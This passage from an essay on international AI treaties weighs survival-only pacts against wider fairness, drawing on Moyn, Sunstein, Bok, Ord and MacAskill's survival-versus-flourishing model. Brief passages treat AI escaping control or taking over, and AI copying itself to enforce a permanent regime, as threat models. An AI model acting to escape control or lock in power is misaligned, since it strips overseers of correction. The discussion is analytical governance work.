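A truce can also be unfair. Rossi (2010), in *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy*, quotes a definition by the philosopher Gerald Gaus in which the division of the gains depends crucially on the parties' relative power. Each party keeps complying only while it thinks that it can't get a better deal, or that a better deal isn't worth the effort. So a country with no AI industry should expect a small share, and a country that becomes stronger has a reason to renegotiate.

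The standard objection to relying on a modus vivendi, that it lapses when the balance of power shifts, is only partly true of a survival pact. Suppose that keeping the pact is worth 5 to a state, winning a race to superintelligence is worth 20, losing it is worth 0, and a catastrophe would subtract 100. If *p* is the state's chance of winning and *d* is the chance of catastrophe if it races, breaking the pact is worth 20*p* − 100*d*.

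With a 20% chance of winning, the state keeps the pact even if it sees no danger, because breaking it is worth at most 4. With a 40% chance, it keeps the pact only if it thinks the danger is above 3%, and with a 90% chance, only if it thinks the danger is above 13%.

A Catholic majority could suppress Protestants without expecting to destroy itself, whereas a country far ahead in AI can still be destroyed if its own system escapes control. Fear of that outcome can therefore keep rivals in a survival pact even after large shifts in power between them. But the leading country would lose its main reason to comply if its engineers decided they had made superintelligence safe, even if they were wrong.

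Real truces may be more stable than this calculation suggests. The political theorist John Horton, whom Rossi quotes, thinks a modus vivendi can mix morality with power. He adds that opponents sometimes find a rough compromise, where everyone gains and concedes something, more acceptable than the outcome of principled public reasoning. A pact that restricts everyone and gives the weaker parties only safety might not have this advantage.

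### A shared minimum as something to talk about

The philosopher Sissela Bok gives a different reason to start small. In *Common Values*, based on lectures she gave in 1994, she looks for values that people can share across nations and religions. A reader's summary of the book, *common values* (2016), lists the rejection of violence, theft and dishonesty. No culture could live on these alone, but according to the bookseller Menrva Books, Bok argues that even the most primitive communities had to work out certain basic values to survive, and that such values can be a starting point for dialogue and cooperation.

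The website Ethics Sage quotes her description of them as the "bare bones" of fuller ideals such as love, truth and respect. Two governments that both condemn lying can still argue about whether a company lies when it withholds a bad test result. The shared minimum gives them a common starting point, though it doesn't settle the argument.

Bok's minimum concerns how people treat each other, and a bare ban on superintelligence has less to do with that. The ban's inspection rules may be a better starting point for the dialogue she wants, because they require rivals to be honest with each other, and the rivals could go on to discuss fuller versions of honesty. That dialogue may still lead nowhere, and the historian Samuel Moyn argues that minimal standards can coexist with neglect of equality.

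### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

Rivals can sometimes cooperate without sharing even a minimal set of values. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about fundamental principle. When they cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people who disagree to show each other respect.

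People can also accept an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about particular cases, as Sunstein (2007) describes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*. The Manchester Compact's call for human control of AI would be an agreement of this kind if governments endorsed the phrase but disagreed about which systems violated it. A numerical limit on training runs would be an agreement on a particular measure.

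An agreement on survival alone is easier to reach than an overlapping consensus because nobody has to change their principles, but for the same reason there is less to make it grow into wider agreement. Berg (2019) nevertheless argues in *Incomplete Ideal Theory* that people can use incompletely theorized agreements to make progress over time. She warns that reform without any ideal in view faces the problem of second best, where a change that looks like an improvement can lead away from the best outcome. She therefore proposes an ideal that doesn't claim to be complete. By that standard, negotiators of a survival pact would need at least a partial idea of what they wanted once survival was secured.

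Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a division within AI policy between people concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people concerned with more advanced systems. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups could support the same law against AI-generated disinformation, one because it harms public debate now and the other because a misinformed society will handle later dangers badly. Stix and Maas suggest similar cooperation on military AI and on norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

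The most relevant precedent is the campaign against anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Scientists stayed largely in agreement on concrete policy goals, built links with officials and with Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. This supports the claim that a united group of experts can influence governments, but the result, as with the Pugwash conferences, was arms control rather than agreement on principle.

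Stix and Maas concede three weaknesses. First, these agreements can be brittle, because people who have not discussed their reasons don't know where their agreement ends. Suppose one government accepts a limit on training runs because it fears losing control of AI, and another because it fears its rival will get ahead. If a new method makes small runs dangerous but gives the second government's rival no advantage, the first government will want a lower limit, but the second may see no need for one.

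A careless agreement may settle on a vague principle, for example that developers should ensure responsible AI development, instead of a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, because it discourages debate about the principle without producing any policy.

Third, such an agreement is a stopgap, and people may adopt it too early. If two groups quickly settle on one policy, they may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another. This could happen even if everybody kept the agreement and it worked as intended. Stix and Maas accept this risk partly because they think AI policy is urgent, though they acknowledge that others may disagree.

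## The case that a bare minimum becomes the limit of ambition

Stix and Maas worried that a quick agreement might cut a useful conversation short. The ceiling view holds that the same thing can happen on a much larger scale, because people who have secured a minimum stop asking for more. The best-known history that seems to fit this view is Samuel Moyn's *Not Enough* (2018), in which he argues that as human rights became the world's highest ideal, the older commitment to material equality quietly disappeared. Moyn is writing about ideals and political movements, so his book bears on treaties only by analogy.

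### A minimum without equality

In *Are human rights enough?* (2017), an essay that makes the same argument, Moyn imagines a kind, modern Croesus who owns everything. He makes sure that everyone has food, water, health care and even holidays, and torture and police states horrify him. Nobody in his world is destitute or oppressed, and Moyn thinks nothing in the idea of human rights forbids one man from owning everything.

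The thought experiment separates two ideals: sufficiency, which concerns how far each person is from having nothing, and equality, which concerns how far apart people are from one another. Suppose the poorest person's income rises from 1 to 10 while the richest person's rises from 100 to 10,000. If 10 is enough to live on, everyone now has enough, but the gap has grown from 99 to 9,990.

(Moyn calls the two ideals a floor and a ceiling. His ceiling is a limit on how far the rich may rise above everyone else, and he wants one. The ceiling in "ceiling view" is a limit on ambition, which he deplores.)

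According to Moyn, governments once pursued both ideals together. After the Depression and the Second World War, welfare states guaranteed citizens a minimum and narrowed the gap between rich and poor. The United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights listed only minimum entitlements, but it belonged to this larger project. The welfare states had serious faults, since they favoured white men and some still ruled empires.

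In the 1970s the governments of former colonies tried to extend both ideals to the whole world. Their proposals for a New International Economic Order aimed at fairness between rich and poor countries. Rich countries listened after the oil shock of 1973, when they feared that sellers of other raw materials would raise their prices too, but the proposals failed. Development experts turned to "basic needs", and the American philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that everybody has a right to subsistence. Human-rights organisations became prominent in the same years. They campaigned mainly against state violence and repression, and seriously took up food, housing and other social rights only after the Cold War. Hardly any of them objected to the gap between rich and poor, which was widening in many countries as governments freed markets and cut welfare.

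The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it best to build the minimum first and limit inequality afterwards, much as someone might hope to start with survival and go on to fairness. Moyn accepts that this order could work in theory, but he draws the opposite lesson from the welfare states, which made some progress on both by pursuing them together.

### Displacement or coincidence

In this history, the pursuit of a minimum may have caused the neglect of equality, or both may have happened in the same decades for largely separate reasons. Only the first explanation would be a reason to expect a survival agreement to hold back wider cooperation.

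The political theorist Wendy Brown had already argued that human rights can displace other political projects. As the legal scholar Paul O'Connell reports in Critical Legal Thinking's *Human Rights* (2015), she said that the language of human rights organises political space, often with the aim of monopolising it, and that people find it hard to pursue several projects of liberation at once. O'Connell disagrees, because movements such as Brazil's landless workers and South Africa's Abahlali baseMjondolo talk about rights as well as distribution and democracy.

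His examples show that a movement can ask for both a minimum and more, but not how often movements do so or which of the two requests governments listen to. *The In/determinacy of Human Rights* (2015), a reply on the same website, describes Brown as claiming that human rights colonise the ground on which people make radical demands. That could happen even if activists kept asking for more than the minimum.

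In the 1970s, human-rights organisations condemned the violence of Chile's dictatorship without connecting it to the free-market policies that came with it. The journalist Naomi Klein argues that this helped the policies escape blame. Moyn calls her charge exaggerated and implausible. In *Bias and Exclusion in Human Rights History* (2018), he adds that the organisations didn't cause the policies to succeed by not opposing them, unless one assumes that they had a duty to do so.

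Moyn therefore rejects displacement when he discusses it directly, but some of his writing suggests it. He writes that human rights have "occupied the global imagination", and in *Human Rights Are Not Enough*, an article in The Nation, he criticises people for treating them as a panacea. Katharine Young's review of the book for Inference takes him to imply that the human-rights movement crowded out more effective opponents of free-market policies.

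Coincidence explains most of the evidence at least as well. Moyn notes that the phrase "human rights" overtook the word "socialism" in print around 1989. But communist governments were collapsing across eastern Europe that year, which would have damaged socialism's reputation whatever human-rights campaigners did. Inequality also grew in China, where Amnesty International is very unlikely to have distracted the government from preventing it.

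The 1940s fit the ceiling view even less well. Moyn says that governments in that decade managed economic policy above the national level only to avoid catastrophe in case individual states mismanaged their economies. The Universal Declaration set only a minimum. Yet these narrow international agreements did not stop many of the same governments from building the most materially egalitarian economies of modern times at home.

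The best evidence for displacement is the turn to basic needs. Julia Dehm, in Tocqueville 21's *Rights as Potential Sites of Distributive Struggle*, reads Moyn as showing that this turn circumvented more radical demands for equality, and Moyn thinks American policy was clearly an alternative to what the former colonies were asking for. If a powerful government offers to feed the hungry to avoid discussing the terms of trade, the minimum is working as the ceiling view predicts. But the former colonies' demands already faced strong opposition, and in Moyn's account the debt crisis of the early 1980s ended them. To establish displacement, a historian would have to find governments that supported the New International Economic Order and gave it up because they were offered help with basic needs.

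This history also partly supports the stepping-stone view. Young says that Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch were indifferent to economic and social rights until the early 2000s, so both eventually added aims. Moyn agrees with another critic, Peter Rosenblum, that much of this change came from campaigners for other causes moving into a human-rights movement that had not served them. An organisation with a narrow purpose and a good reputation can evidently attract people with wider purposes. Here the widening took decades and, by Moyn's account, has still not extended to equality.

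### Was the minimum only a beginning?

Shue's *Basic Rights* is about the least that every person, government and corporation may be made to do. He described larger ideals as "not denied but simply deferred for another occasion". A negotiator who wanted to sign a survival pact now and discuss fairness later could say much the same.

Moyn suspects that Shue had begun to consider rejecting equality as an ideal, rather than just postponing it. In 1976 Shue had insisted that nobody could settle a policy on food aid without asking whether the world's wealth was fairly divided. But in the book he twice quoted the political scientist James Scott's remark that peasants ask that everyone have a living, not that everyone be equal.

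But Shue also had a good argument for putting the minimum first. Rawls held that the better-off may gain only if the worst-off gain too. Shue objected that a society could obey this rule while people went on drowning "with less and less water over their heads", and he wanted every head above water before anything else. This is the survival-first view applied to poverty. In the terms used for treaties, his minimum was narrow but deep. It covered few rights, but he argued that every right requires others to respect it, to protect people from third parties who would violate it, and to make sure that people can enjoy it. The United Nations later adopted a version of this scheme.

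Charles Jones (2021), in an article also called *Are human rights enough?*, argues that Moyn misdescribes human rights and fails to show that Shue's theory has the faults Moyn finds in human rights. Jones agrees that human rights are not enough for global justice, but he argues that they do place some limit on inequality. His example is a right to democracy. If people have that right, nobody may be so rich that wealth gives them power over everyone else, which would rule out Croesus. A minimum can therefore contain some fairness, depending on its content, but a ban on superintelligence contains much less than a right to democracy.

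Gráinne de Búrca, a law professor at New York University, is harsher. In *Shaming Human Rights* (2018), she finds it odd that Moyn criticises the human-rights movement rather than capitalism. The movement failed to stop inequality growing, but so did democracy, and she asks whether he has lost faith in democracy too. She doubts that American campaigners for racial equality see police violence and poverty as separate problems. She adds that politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez campaign for rights and redistribution together. She also complains that Moyn points towards socialism without explaining how his version would avoid the oppression of earlier ones.

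Moyn had by then answered similar objections from other critics. He admits to being selective about which human-rights groups he covers. In *Constraint, Flexibility, and Human Rights* (2018), he agrees that human rights could serve equality in different economic conditions, but he finds the record discouraging. He argues that a more generous minimum need not reduce inequality by making the rich pay for it, because social protection has usually worked as collective insurance, which spreads risks without making the rich take responsibility for them. He also says that if human-rights groups have been pursuing equality all along, that only shows how badly they have done. That seems right, but their failure wouldn't show that they had prevented others from achieving equality.

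He also thinks that no society stays open for long unless it is fairly equal, because people who feel cheated elect leaders who attack everybody's rights. This matters even to people who care only about the minimum, because if something similar holds between countries, a survival pact that its poorer members consider unfair may not last.

### Red lines and baselines

S. and Sanjay's brief on AI, cited earlier for its distinction between red lines and baselines, came from a roundtable of about fifty researchers and campaigners in New Delhi in February 2026. S. and Sanjay object that red lines usually govern what people do with a finished AI system. A rule against using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction does not affect who owns the chips, where the data centre gets its water or how much the people who labelled the training data earn.

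A company could obey every such rule and still treat its workers badly. The brief recounts that, after lawsuits and publicity about the conditions of content moderators in Kenya, Meta moved the work to Ghana and kept similar labour practices. S. and Sanjay conclude that rules have to cover the whole chain of production, because a company can leave any one country that enforces them.

They pair each baseline with one or more red lines. For workers who view extreme or traumatic material, the baseline is enforceable protections, including psychological care, the right to refuse harmful tasks without losing their livelihood, and limits on exposure. The red line forbids AI systems that depend on exposing workers to such material without enforceable safeguards. Another baseline requires mechanisms, including trade and tax reforms, that distribute value fairly among the countries whose workers contribute.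 Its red line forbids systems that depend on offshore labour without minimum labour standards and without such mechanisms.

This would make fairness a condition for building AI at all. S. and Sanjay say that today's outsourcing comes without mechanisms for redistributing value, so the last red line, taken literally, might forbid many existing systems.

The brief makes a good case that the usual rules leave out a great deal, but it gives less reason to think that concern about safety is the cause. S. and Sanjay also blame a supposed conflict between regulation and innovation, which has helped voluntary standards replace enforceable law. And they criticise the European Union's AI Act for neglecting the workers who produce AI systems. That law deals with matters such as biased hiring software and workplace surveillance, so a fairly broad agenda can overlook the same people as a narrow one.

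### Claiming success

A low standard can be useful to anyone who wants to avoid a higher one. A company or government meets the standard and announces that it has. Most people who hear this don't know what the standard omits, and assume that somebody has dealt with the problem. When campaigners ask for more, the company or government can truthfully point to its record and make them look unreasonable.

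S. and Sanjay give the example of the "green data centre", a label companies use to present AI infrastructure as sustainable by pointing to their investments in renewable energy. The investments may be real, but the label obscures the total resources consumed, the emissions over the equipment's whole life and the mining of critical minerals. Companies' environmental filings also combine AI with their other operations, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

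S. and Sanjay fault the AI Act for relying on voluntary disclosure and efficiency gains, with no absolute limits on resource use. If a company halves the electricity each query needs but its users send five times as many queries, it can truthfully announce that its system is twice as efficient, even though its total consumption has risen by 150%. This example shows how a company can take credit for a partial achievement, but it is not evidence that such claims have stopped any government from imposing a cap.

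Human-rights lawyers have argued about the same problem. In 1990 a United Nations committee adopted the goal of a "minimum core", meaning essential levels of food, health care, housing and education. Critics have long complained, as Young reports in Inference, that it requires too little of middle- and high-income countries, which can meet the core while doing far less than they could afford. A standard that rose with a country's wealth would be harder to exploit.

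A survival pact would be especially easy to call a success, because its members would only have to point out that no catastrophe had happened. If the risk of one were 2% a year, a pact that did nothing would still have a 98% chance of getting through any given year safely.

### Could anyone have obtained more?

To show that a minimum held anybody back, critics have to show that a more ambitious agreement was attainable. Listing what the minimum leaves out is not enough, since every agreement leaves out nearly everything. If nothing more ambitious was attainable, the parties were choosing between the minimum and no agreement, and they gave up no fairness by choosing the minimum.

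Moyn's own history suggests that Shue would have failed if he had asked for equality between countries. The philosopher Charles Beitz, who argued for global equality, found it "hard to be optimistic about the prospects" of a political coalition for it in the rich countries. Even Shue's far more modest request, that governments accept a duty to help people subsist, failed in Washington. According to Moyn, President Carter's administration treated basic needs as rhetoric, and Ronald Reagan won the presidency in the year that *Basic Rights* appeared.

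Moyn also says that welfare states limited inequality only when powerful people feared a well-organised labour movement at home and communism abroad. He calls this a "reformism of fear", a phrase he borrows from the historian Pierre Rosanvallon. If he is right, how much the weak obtain depends less on how much they ask for than on whether the strong are afraid to refuse them. Oil producers briefly gave rich countries reason to be afraid in 1973. Critics of a narrow AI pact would need to say who could do that now.

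The little evidence from AI diplomacy supports the same conclusion. S. and Sanjay report that during South Africa's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, negotiators diluted proposals to bring labour and mineral extraction into AI governance after advanced economies objected. They rightly present this as an example of resistance to their ideas, but the advanced economies objected because they didn't want the broader terms, and no survival agreement was in force that could have caused the resistance.

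Critics can fairly answer that they don't have to prove full equality was within reach. A survival pact that also gave poorer members some computing time would be fairer than one that didn't, and much easier to obtain than a new economic order. Wealthy governments also sometimes lose. As Young recounts in Inference, the United Nations General Assembly declared a right to water in 2010, after protests against privatisation, although the United States and other industrialised countries objected or abstained. Opponents also pushed back privatisation in some places, including Bolivia. Rich countries give up much less under a declaration than they would under redistribution, but the campaigners got more than those countries had wanted to give.

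Critics can also argue that what is attainable depends on what people demanded over the previous twenty years. If everyone asks only for the minimum, nobody builds the movement that could win more. This is probably partly true, but people can use the same argument to excuse any failed demand, however unrealistic.

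## How much is lost if cooperation stops at survival

If the ceiling view is right, a survival agreement prevents some of the wider cooperation its signatories might otherwise have reached. That loss could be terrible or small. Philosophers who study the long-term future have debated a similar question, whether to concentrate on preventing catastrophe or on improving the world that survives.

### Why survival might come first

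The philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He defines existential catastrophe as the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. A permanent world dictatorship would count, even if nobody died. So a pact that covers only extinction and the loss of human control over AI leaves out some of the catastrophes maxipok is meant to prevent.

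Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), makes survival the first of three steps. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Then comes the long reflection, a long and safe period in which people debate what kind of future would be best. They start to build that future only after the reflection. The first step is demanding. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, catastrophe would come after about 100 centuries on average. If it instead fell by a tenth every century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90%. A 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI would be only the beginning of reaching existential security.

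The main reason to put survival first, as Ord does, is that survivors may be able to repair other failures, while extinction is permanent. If a treaty divides power unfairly, for example, the losers can spend the next century trying to change it. People can accept this argument without thinking that survival matters more than fairness, because even someone who cares only about fairness needs there to be people to treat fairly. The argument also suits anyone who is unsure what a good future would be like, since survivors have time to find out.

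Suppose humanity could last a million years, and an unfair settlement halves the value of people's lives for the first 200 years. The settlement would remove 0.01% of the total value, whereas extinction at the start would remove all of it. But if nobody ever corrects the settlement, it would remove 50%.

### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, argues that improving the futures in which people survive is of roughly the same priority as making survival more likely. He approximates the value of the future as

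value ≈ *S* × *F*

*S*, for Surviving, is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F*, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if people do survive, as a fraction of the best feasible future. In *Supplement* (2026), a more formal companion to the essays, MacAskill puts the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Futures after a catastrophe drop out of the formula because, by definition, they are worth almost nothing. (*S* is a probability, unlike the small *s* in the negotiators' calculation, which was the value of survival alone.)

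MacAskill thinks *S* is probably above 0.8 and *F* below 0.1. If *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, while raising *F* only to 0.2 would raise it to 0.16. The next table shows how much people would gain by solving either problem completely.

| *S* | *F* | Value now | Gain if *S* rises to 1 | Gain if *F* rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
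| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Poor futures are a problem 36 times as large as catastrophe in the first row, while catastrophe is 16 times as large as poor futures in the last. The two are equal when *S* equals *F*, so if *F* is 0.1, poor futures are the larger problem unless the chance of catastrophe is above 90%.

MacAskill considers figures like those in the first two rows reasonable. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), he cites forecasts of extinction this century of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, along with Ord's estimate of 16% for existential catastrophe. But he says the argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely, and many supporters of a treaty against superintelligence want one because they think so.

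Even if the first row is right, it isn't a reason to refuse a survival pact. Suppose a pact would raise *S* from 0.8 to 0.9 without affecting *F*. The value of the future would rise by an eighth, whether *F* was 0.1 or 0.9. Signing is therefore worthwhile unless the pact cuts *F* by more than a ninth. Expecting a mediocre future is still a good reason to work on improving it.

*F* also measures much more than fairness between countries. MacAskill worries about subtle moral mistakes people might make thousands of years from now, and about how they will use the resources of other star systems. A clause that gave poorer countries some computing time might hardly change *F*. An *F* of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that a pact without fairness loses 90% of the future's value.

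### Are good futures rare?

MacAskill's low figure for *F* comes from essays he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. The essays compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition will probably succeed if the island is large and close, if the crew navigates well, or if the ship can send out several boats and only one has to arrive. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the island is small and people are unlikely to steer towards it.

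They accept that life could become wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what was possible. MacAskill gives the example of Cockaigne, a medieval fantasy of a land with unlimited food and sex. Medieval peasants would probably think today's rich countries were Cockaigne, but these countries are far from perfect.

Most people would judge differently. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) acknowledge that common sense gives a world of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war and hardly any suffering, at least a significant fraction of the best possible value. A government that agreed, and expected the survivors to build something like that world, would put *F* well above 0.1 and have more reason to concentrate on survival.

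### The case against maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi think that maxipok can recommend harmful actions. They imagine that terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%, because the world would be more authoritarian and less diverse. If the future without this government is worth 1 if civilisation survives, refusing has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and accepting has an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Maxipok recommends accepting, even though refusing is better. If the risk of extinction were 10%, refusing would have an expected value of 0.90, and the world government would be the better choice.

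The rule works best if futures are either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and discuss three arguments for it.

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best form of society over time. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the arguments.

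Alternatively, value may have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. Some futures in which people survive could then be much worse than extinction.

Finally, the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it are worth much. MacAskill and Assadi are unsure whether this is true, but they point out that several groups might divide the universe between them. If one group used its share well and the others wasted theirs, the future's value could be anywhere from almost nothing to the maximum, depending on the size of that group's share. An agreement that changes which countries hold power over AI could therefore affect both how good and how fair the distant future is.

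These arguments seem strong enough to show that preventing catastrophe isn't all that matters. They are weaker against maxipok as a rule of thumb, which is how Bostrom presented it, because a rule of thumb can have exceptions. MacAskill and Assadi would replace it with the principle that people should avoid harmful irreversible events and improve any that do occur. Their principle covers more of what matters, but rivals would have to agree on which irreversible changes are improvements. They can agree to avoid extinction without settling that question.

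### Do bad arrangements last?

Dictatorships have ended and empires have broken up, but MacAskill and Assadi expect AI to make it possible for injustice to last indefinitely, even if people survive. They use "lock-in" for a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century.

Political control could become permanent if a government or a group of governments ordered an advanced AI to enforce a constitution. Human officials die, retire and change their minds, but an AI could copy itself exactly, store the copies in many places and check them against the original to make sure that its goals had not changed. Space settlement could have the same effect if defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, because whoever arrives first may then keep it indefinitely. Events well before either point could also have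 permanent effects. A dictator who was secure for only ten years might use that time to find a way of staying for another twenty, and then acquire AI that made the regime permanent.

Nobody has run a state in this way, and it might not work. For instance, an AI that kept learning could come to interpret its constitution differently. But past regimes lacked these tools, so their fall is weak evidence that future ones would fall.

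### Survival and flourishing may be connected

MacAskill's formula is easiest to use if *S* and *F* are independent, but he doubts that they are. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and *F* is 19%. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and *F* is 1%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the world is badly run is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%, and the average value of *F* falls from 10% to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth only about a fifth of what it would be if *S* and *F* were independent.

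MacAskill also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Nobody knows how much an AI could do with a given amount of computing power. If it could do a great deal, AI is more likely to take over, but a civilisation that stays in control can also create more value. A world in which someone prevents a takeover may therefore have more to gain than average. MacAskill thinks this argument is weaker, though he calls the matter debatable.

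How people prevent the catastrophe also matters. A badly run world might survive through luck or the work of one clever engineer, but rivals who survive by negotiating a treaty and keeping it have shown that they can cooperate, so their future is probably better than the example suggests. A treaty could also improve *F* directly. MacAskill and Assadi include international agreements to slow AI development among the ways to improve the long-term future, because such agreements would give people more time to think before making irreversible decisions.

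### Can anyone improve the future on purpose?

*F* might be the larger problem but still the wrong one to work on if nobody knows how to raise it. MacAskill says that if his case fails, this is probably why. Companies and governments can stockpile protective equipment or pay for AI safety research without anyone else's agreement, but settling the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space would probably take international regulation, which some people would oppose out of self-interest. Useful work on *F* might also take years, and superintelligence may exist by then.

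He answers that work on AI safety and engineered pandemics also looked hopeless a decade ago, and that some of the easier opportunities to improve *F* should remain because so few people have tried.

This neglect is a reason to work on *F*, since the first people to work on a problem usually achieve the most. MacAskill expects survival to attract attention anyway because most people want to live. The American government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. He writes that there would have to be a "truly major failure of rationality" for the risk to remain high.

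In the comments on MacAskill's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why that would be surprising. People spend more time and money on their local sports team than on research into ageing, although ageing kills nearly everyone who doesn't die of something else first. If Shah is right, the desire to live won't by itself produce a survival treaty, and negotiators can't rely on others to secure one.

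Another commenter, Ben West, said that interventions which reliably improve the future are hard to find, and that preventing extinction often looks like one of the most reliable. For example, giving legal rights to digital beings might protect them from harm, but those beings could soon outnumber humans and take power from them. JackM raised the opposite concern, that survival is good only if the future it leads to is good. MacAskill agreed with JackM's main point, but accepted that any particular attempt to improve the future might turn out badly. He assumes in his model that *F* is positive, because raising *S* would do harm if *F* were negative.

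### A place to stop on the way

MacAskill is wary of planning the best possible future because most past utopias look dreadful now. In *Viatopia* (2026), he instead proposes aiming for an intermediate state from which society is on track to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who has no idea what career to choose can still see that a good education will help. The long reflection is one version of viatopia, though there could be others.

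MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. People would also need to keep many futures open, reflect on their values, and make collective decisions in ways that favour better arguments over time. A survival agreement would provide the low risk of catastrophe and perhaps some practice in avoiding conflict, but it would do little about the rest.

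*Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that viatopia could win wide support because most people are content once their main needs and desires are met. With the wealth from advanced AI, keeping them satisfied might not be difficult. That seems plausible for the public, but rulers may be harder to satisfy. A government that censors its critics has reason to resist a process in which better arguments win, so rivals might find viatopia nearly as hard to agree on as justice.

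### What a negotiator should look for

The loss from stopping at survival depends mainly on whether people can correct the agreement's faults later. Suppose *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1 without a pact. A proposed pact would raise *S* to 0.9, but it would also give two governments a dominance over AI that would halve *F* if it became permanent. Signing would reduce the value of the future from 0.08 to 0.045 if nobody could undo this dominance, but would raise it to 0.09 if people were certain to undo it before it did lasting damage. Signing is therefore better if the chance of correction is above about 78%.

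When the danger is greater, correction matters less. If the same pact raised *S* from 0.2 to 0.6, signing would be better even with no chance of correction (0.03 versus 0.02).

The negotiator also has to ask what would happen to *F* without the pact. A country that won a race to superintelligence might make its own power permanent, with nobody left to object. A flawed pact between two governments could be easier to correct than one country's permanent power.

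Some clauses would make governments more likely to correct a treaty's faults. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that governments should have to explicitly reauthorise major treaties to keep them. But if a whole survival treaty lapsed, its protection would end too. Negotiators could instead let the council seats and voting rules expire after, say, fifteen years and keep the ban on dangerous AI in force. Countries that had failed to get an early deal on sharing AI's gains would then know when they could next bargain over who runs the treaty. The US and China would probably resist such a clause because it would put their own seats at risk.

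## Why agreement by consent moves at the pace of the least willing

A government that holds power under a treaty can usually refuse changes that would take that power away. The political scientist Arild Underdal described a more general version of this problem in a 1980 book on managing fisheries. According to his law of the least ambitious program, which Hovi and Sprinz quote, collective action goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. The law applies when all the significant parties must agree to a measure and consider it only on its own merits.

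### Underdal's law

Suppose five countries are negotiating a cut in the computing power they use to train AI. The largest cuts they would accept are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 5%. If all five must sign the same terms, the cut will be 5%, even though four of them would have accepted 20%.

Underdal assumed that governments weigh the consequences of an agreement rationally and care only about their own gains. He acknowledged that arguments, payments or political pressure can sometimes move a reluctant party. In 1998 he added that only pivotal parties, those an agreement can't do without, have a veto in practice. If the fifth country has hardly any computers, the other four can leave it out and cut by 20%. Even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect without the United States.

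A pact that covers only survival leaves parties to judge each measure mostly on its own merits, because negotiators have little else to offer a pivotal country that dislikes strict limits. If that country wants something else, such as better access to chips, including it in the pact could persuade the country to accept stricter limits.

The least willing party may also differ from one aim to another. A country with no AI companies may readily accept a ban on dangerous training, while a country with several may oppose the ban and oppose sharing its profits even more. If both can veto any change, the parties may tighten the pact for years without addressing fairness.

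### Vetoes that protect strict rules

Hovi and Sprinz think the law holds less often than people suppose. Many international bodies can decide by majority. The International Whaling Commission, for example, can amend its main rules with three-quarters of the votes. But bodies often don't use these powers. In a database of environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47% of cases but the practice in 79%.

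The law also assumes that each country does as it likes if talks fail. When an older agreement stays in force instead, the veto helps whoever likes that agreement best. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could have stopped the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in force, any permanent member could keep them there, because lifting them took a new decision. Similarly, Britain's proposals in 1996–97 to limit the effects of some of the European Court of Justice's rulings were the least ambitious program, but they failed because changing the treaties required unanimity.

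The order of voting can determine which treaty passes. Suppose a keen state and a reluctant state each have a veto, and both would prefer either a strict treaty or a mild one to none. If they vote on the strict treaty first, the reluctant state vetoes it, knowing the keen state will then settle for the mild one. If they vote on the mild treaty first, the keen state vetoes it, and the reluctant state then accepts the strict one.

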